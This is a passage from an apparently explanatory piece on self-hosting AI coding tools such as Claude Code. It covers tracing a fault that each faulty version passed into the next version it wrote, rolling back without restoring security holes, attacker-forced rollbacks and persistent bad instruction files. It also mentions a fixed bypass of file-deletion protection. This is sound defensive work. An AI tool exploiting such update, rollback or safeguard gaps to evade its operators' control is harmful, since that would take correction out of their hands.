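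For a self-hosting tool, the most lasting damage may be in its own source code. Suppose a company releases a version every day, and version 48 has a fault that makes the tool lose information about why it wrote certain lines. The team discovers the fault after 15 days. Versions 48 to 62 all had it, and each wrote the next version's changes, so the team now has to re-examine the changes in all 15 releases from version 49 to version 63.

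Daily releases are realistic. Claude Code advanced 335 version numbers in 330 days, from 2.1.0 on January 7, 2026 to 2.1.335, which Releasebot's *Anthropic Release Notes* (2026) first recorded on December 3. The idle-session bug of spring 2026 lasted 15 days.

At 200 changes a day, as in the earlier example, the team has 3,000 to check, which would take 500 hours at ten minutes each. Without good records, it has to check them all or guess which ones the fault affected. If the fault affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour, and the records show that 4% of the changes came from such sessions, the team can start with those 120 changes, which would take 20 hours.

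The team should begin with the updater, the permission check and the tests, where a fault can do the most harm. Tests written during those 15 days may pass code that has the same mistakes, so older tests are more reliable. Version 47 or a different coding tool can help look for faults, but either may read instruction files that the faulty versions changed. The contamination experiments showed that later work on clean tasks may not remove a bad instruction, so someone has to check those files too.

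The team could instead return the source code itself to its state before version 48. This removes the bad changes along with nearly 3,000 others, including any security fixes, and somebody would have to redo the useful work. Going back this way makes sense after one bad day, but rarely after 15. The harm from a fault therefore depends heavily on how quickly the team notices it. If engineers had been writing the tool's source with a proven older version, version 48 would have written none of these changes.

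### Rolling back past a security fix

Rollback also conflicts with the rule that an updater should refuse old versions. This rule stops attackers from reusing a signed release with a known security hole, but users need an old version when a new release fails.

Claude Code had a gap of this kind in October 2026. Windows Forum's *Claude Code 2.1.288 Fixes Dangerous rm Bypass, but npm Stable Lags* (2026) reports that version 2.1.288 fixed a bypass of its protection against deleting critical files, while the stable channel on npm still offered 2.1.285. If 2.1.288 had turned out to damage files in some other way, going back to 2.1.285 would have restored the bypass.

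One solution is to publish the old code again under a higher number. If version 49 fails, the company can rebuild version 48, sign it as version 50 and send it out as a normal update. Updaters can then keep refusing lower numbers, so an attacker can't install the original version 48. If version 49 contained a security fix, the engineers should add only that fix to version 48 before they rebuild it. They still need to test the combination, which takes time they may not have during an emergency.

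The other solution is to allow older versions down to a fixed minimum, as Anthropic's minimum-version setting for Claude Code does. A minimum of 2.1.120 would have blocked the return to 2.1.119 in the April incident, so an organisation shouldn't automatically raise its minimum to the newest version. It should raise the minimum when a version has a serious security hole, and make sure that at least two working versions are still allowed.

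An attacker might also try to cause a rollback by blocking the network or filling the disk so that a new version fails its health checks. The supervisor may then restore an older version with a security hole that the attacker knows how to use. The supervisor therefore has to check the minimum allowed version before every rollback, and it should read that minimum from a signed file that the tool can't edit.

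Background processes also complicate a rollback. According to the release notes for 2.1.200, a reinstalled older build of Claude Code could take over the background process from a newer one. Anthropic fixed this by comparing when it had built each version. The fix prevents accidental takeovers, but after a deliberate rollback the newer, faulty version might keep running in the background. A supervisor has to stop every part of the new version before starting the old one.

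When no version is both working and safe, the supervisor should stop the tool and leave only the means of repair. Anthropic has a similar setting that lets organisations require a range of approved Claude Code versions. Claude Code exits at startup if its version is outside the range, but its commands for updating, installing and diagnosing problems still work.
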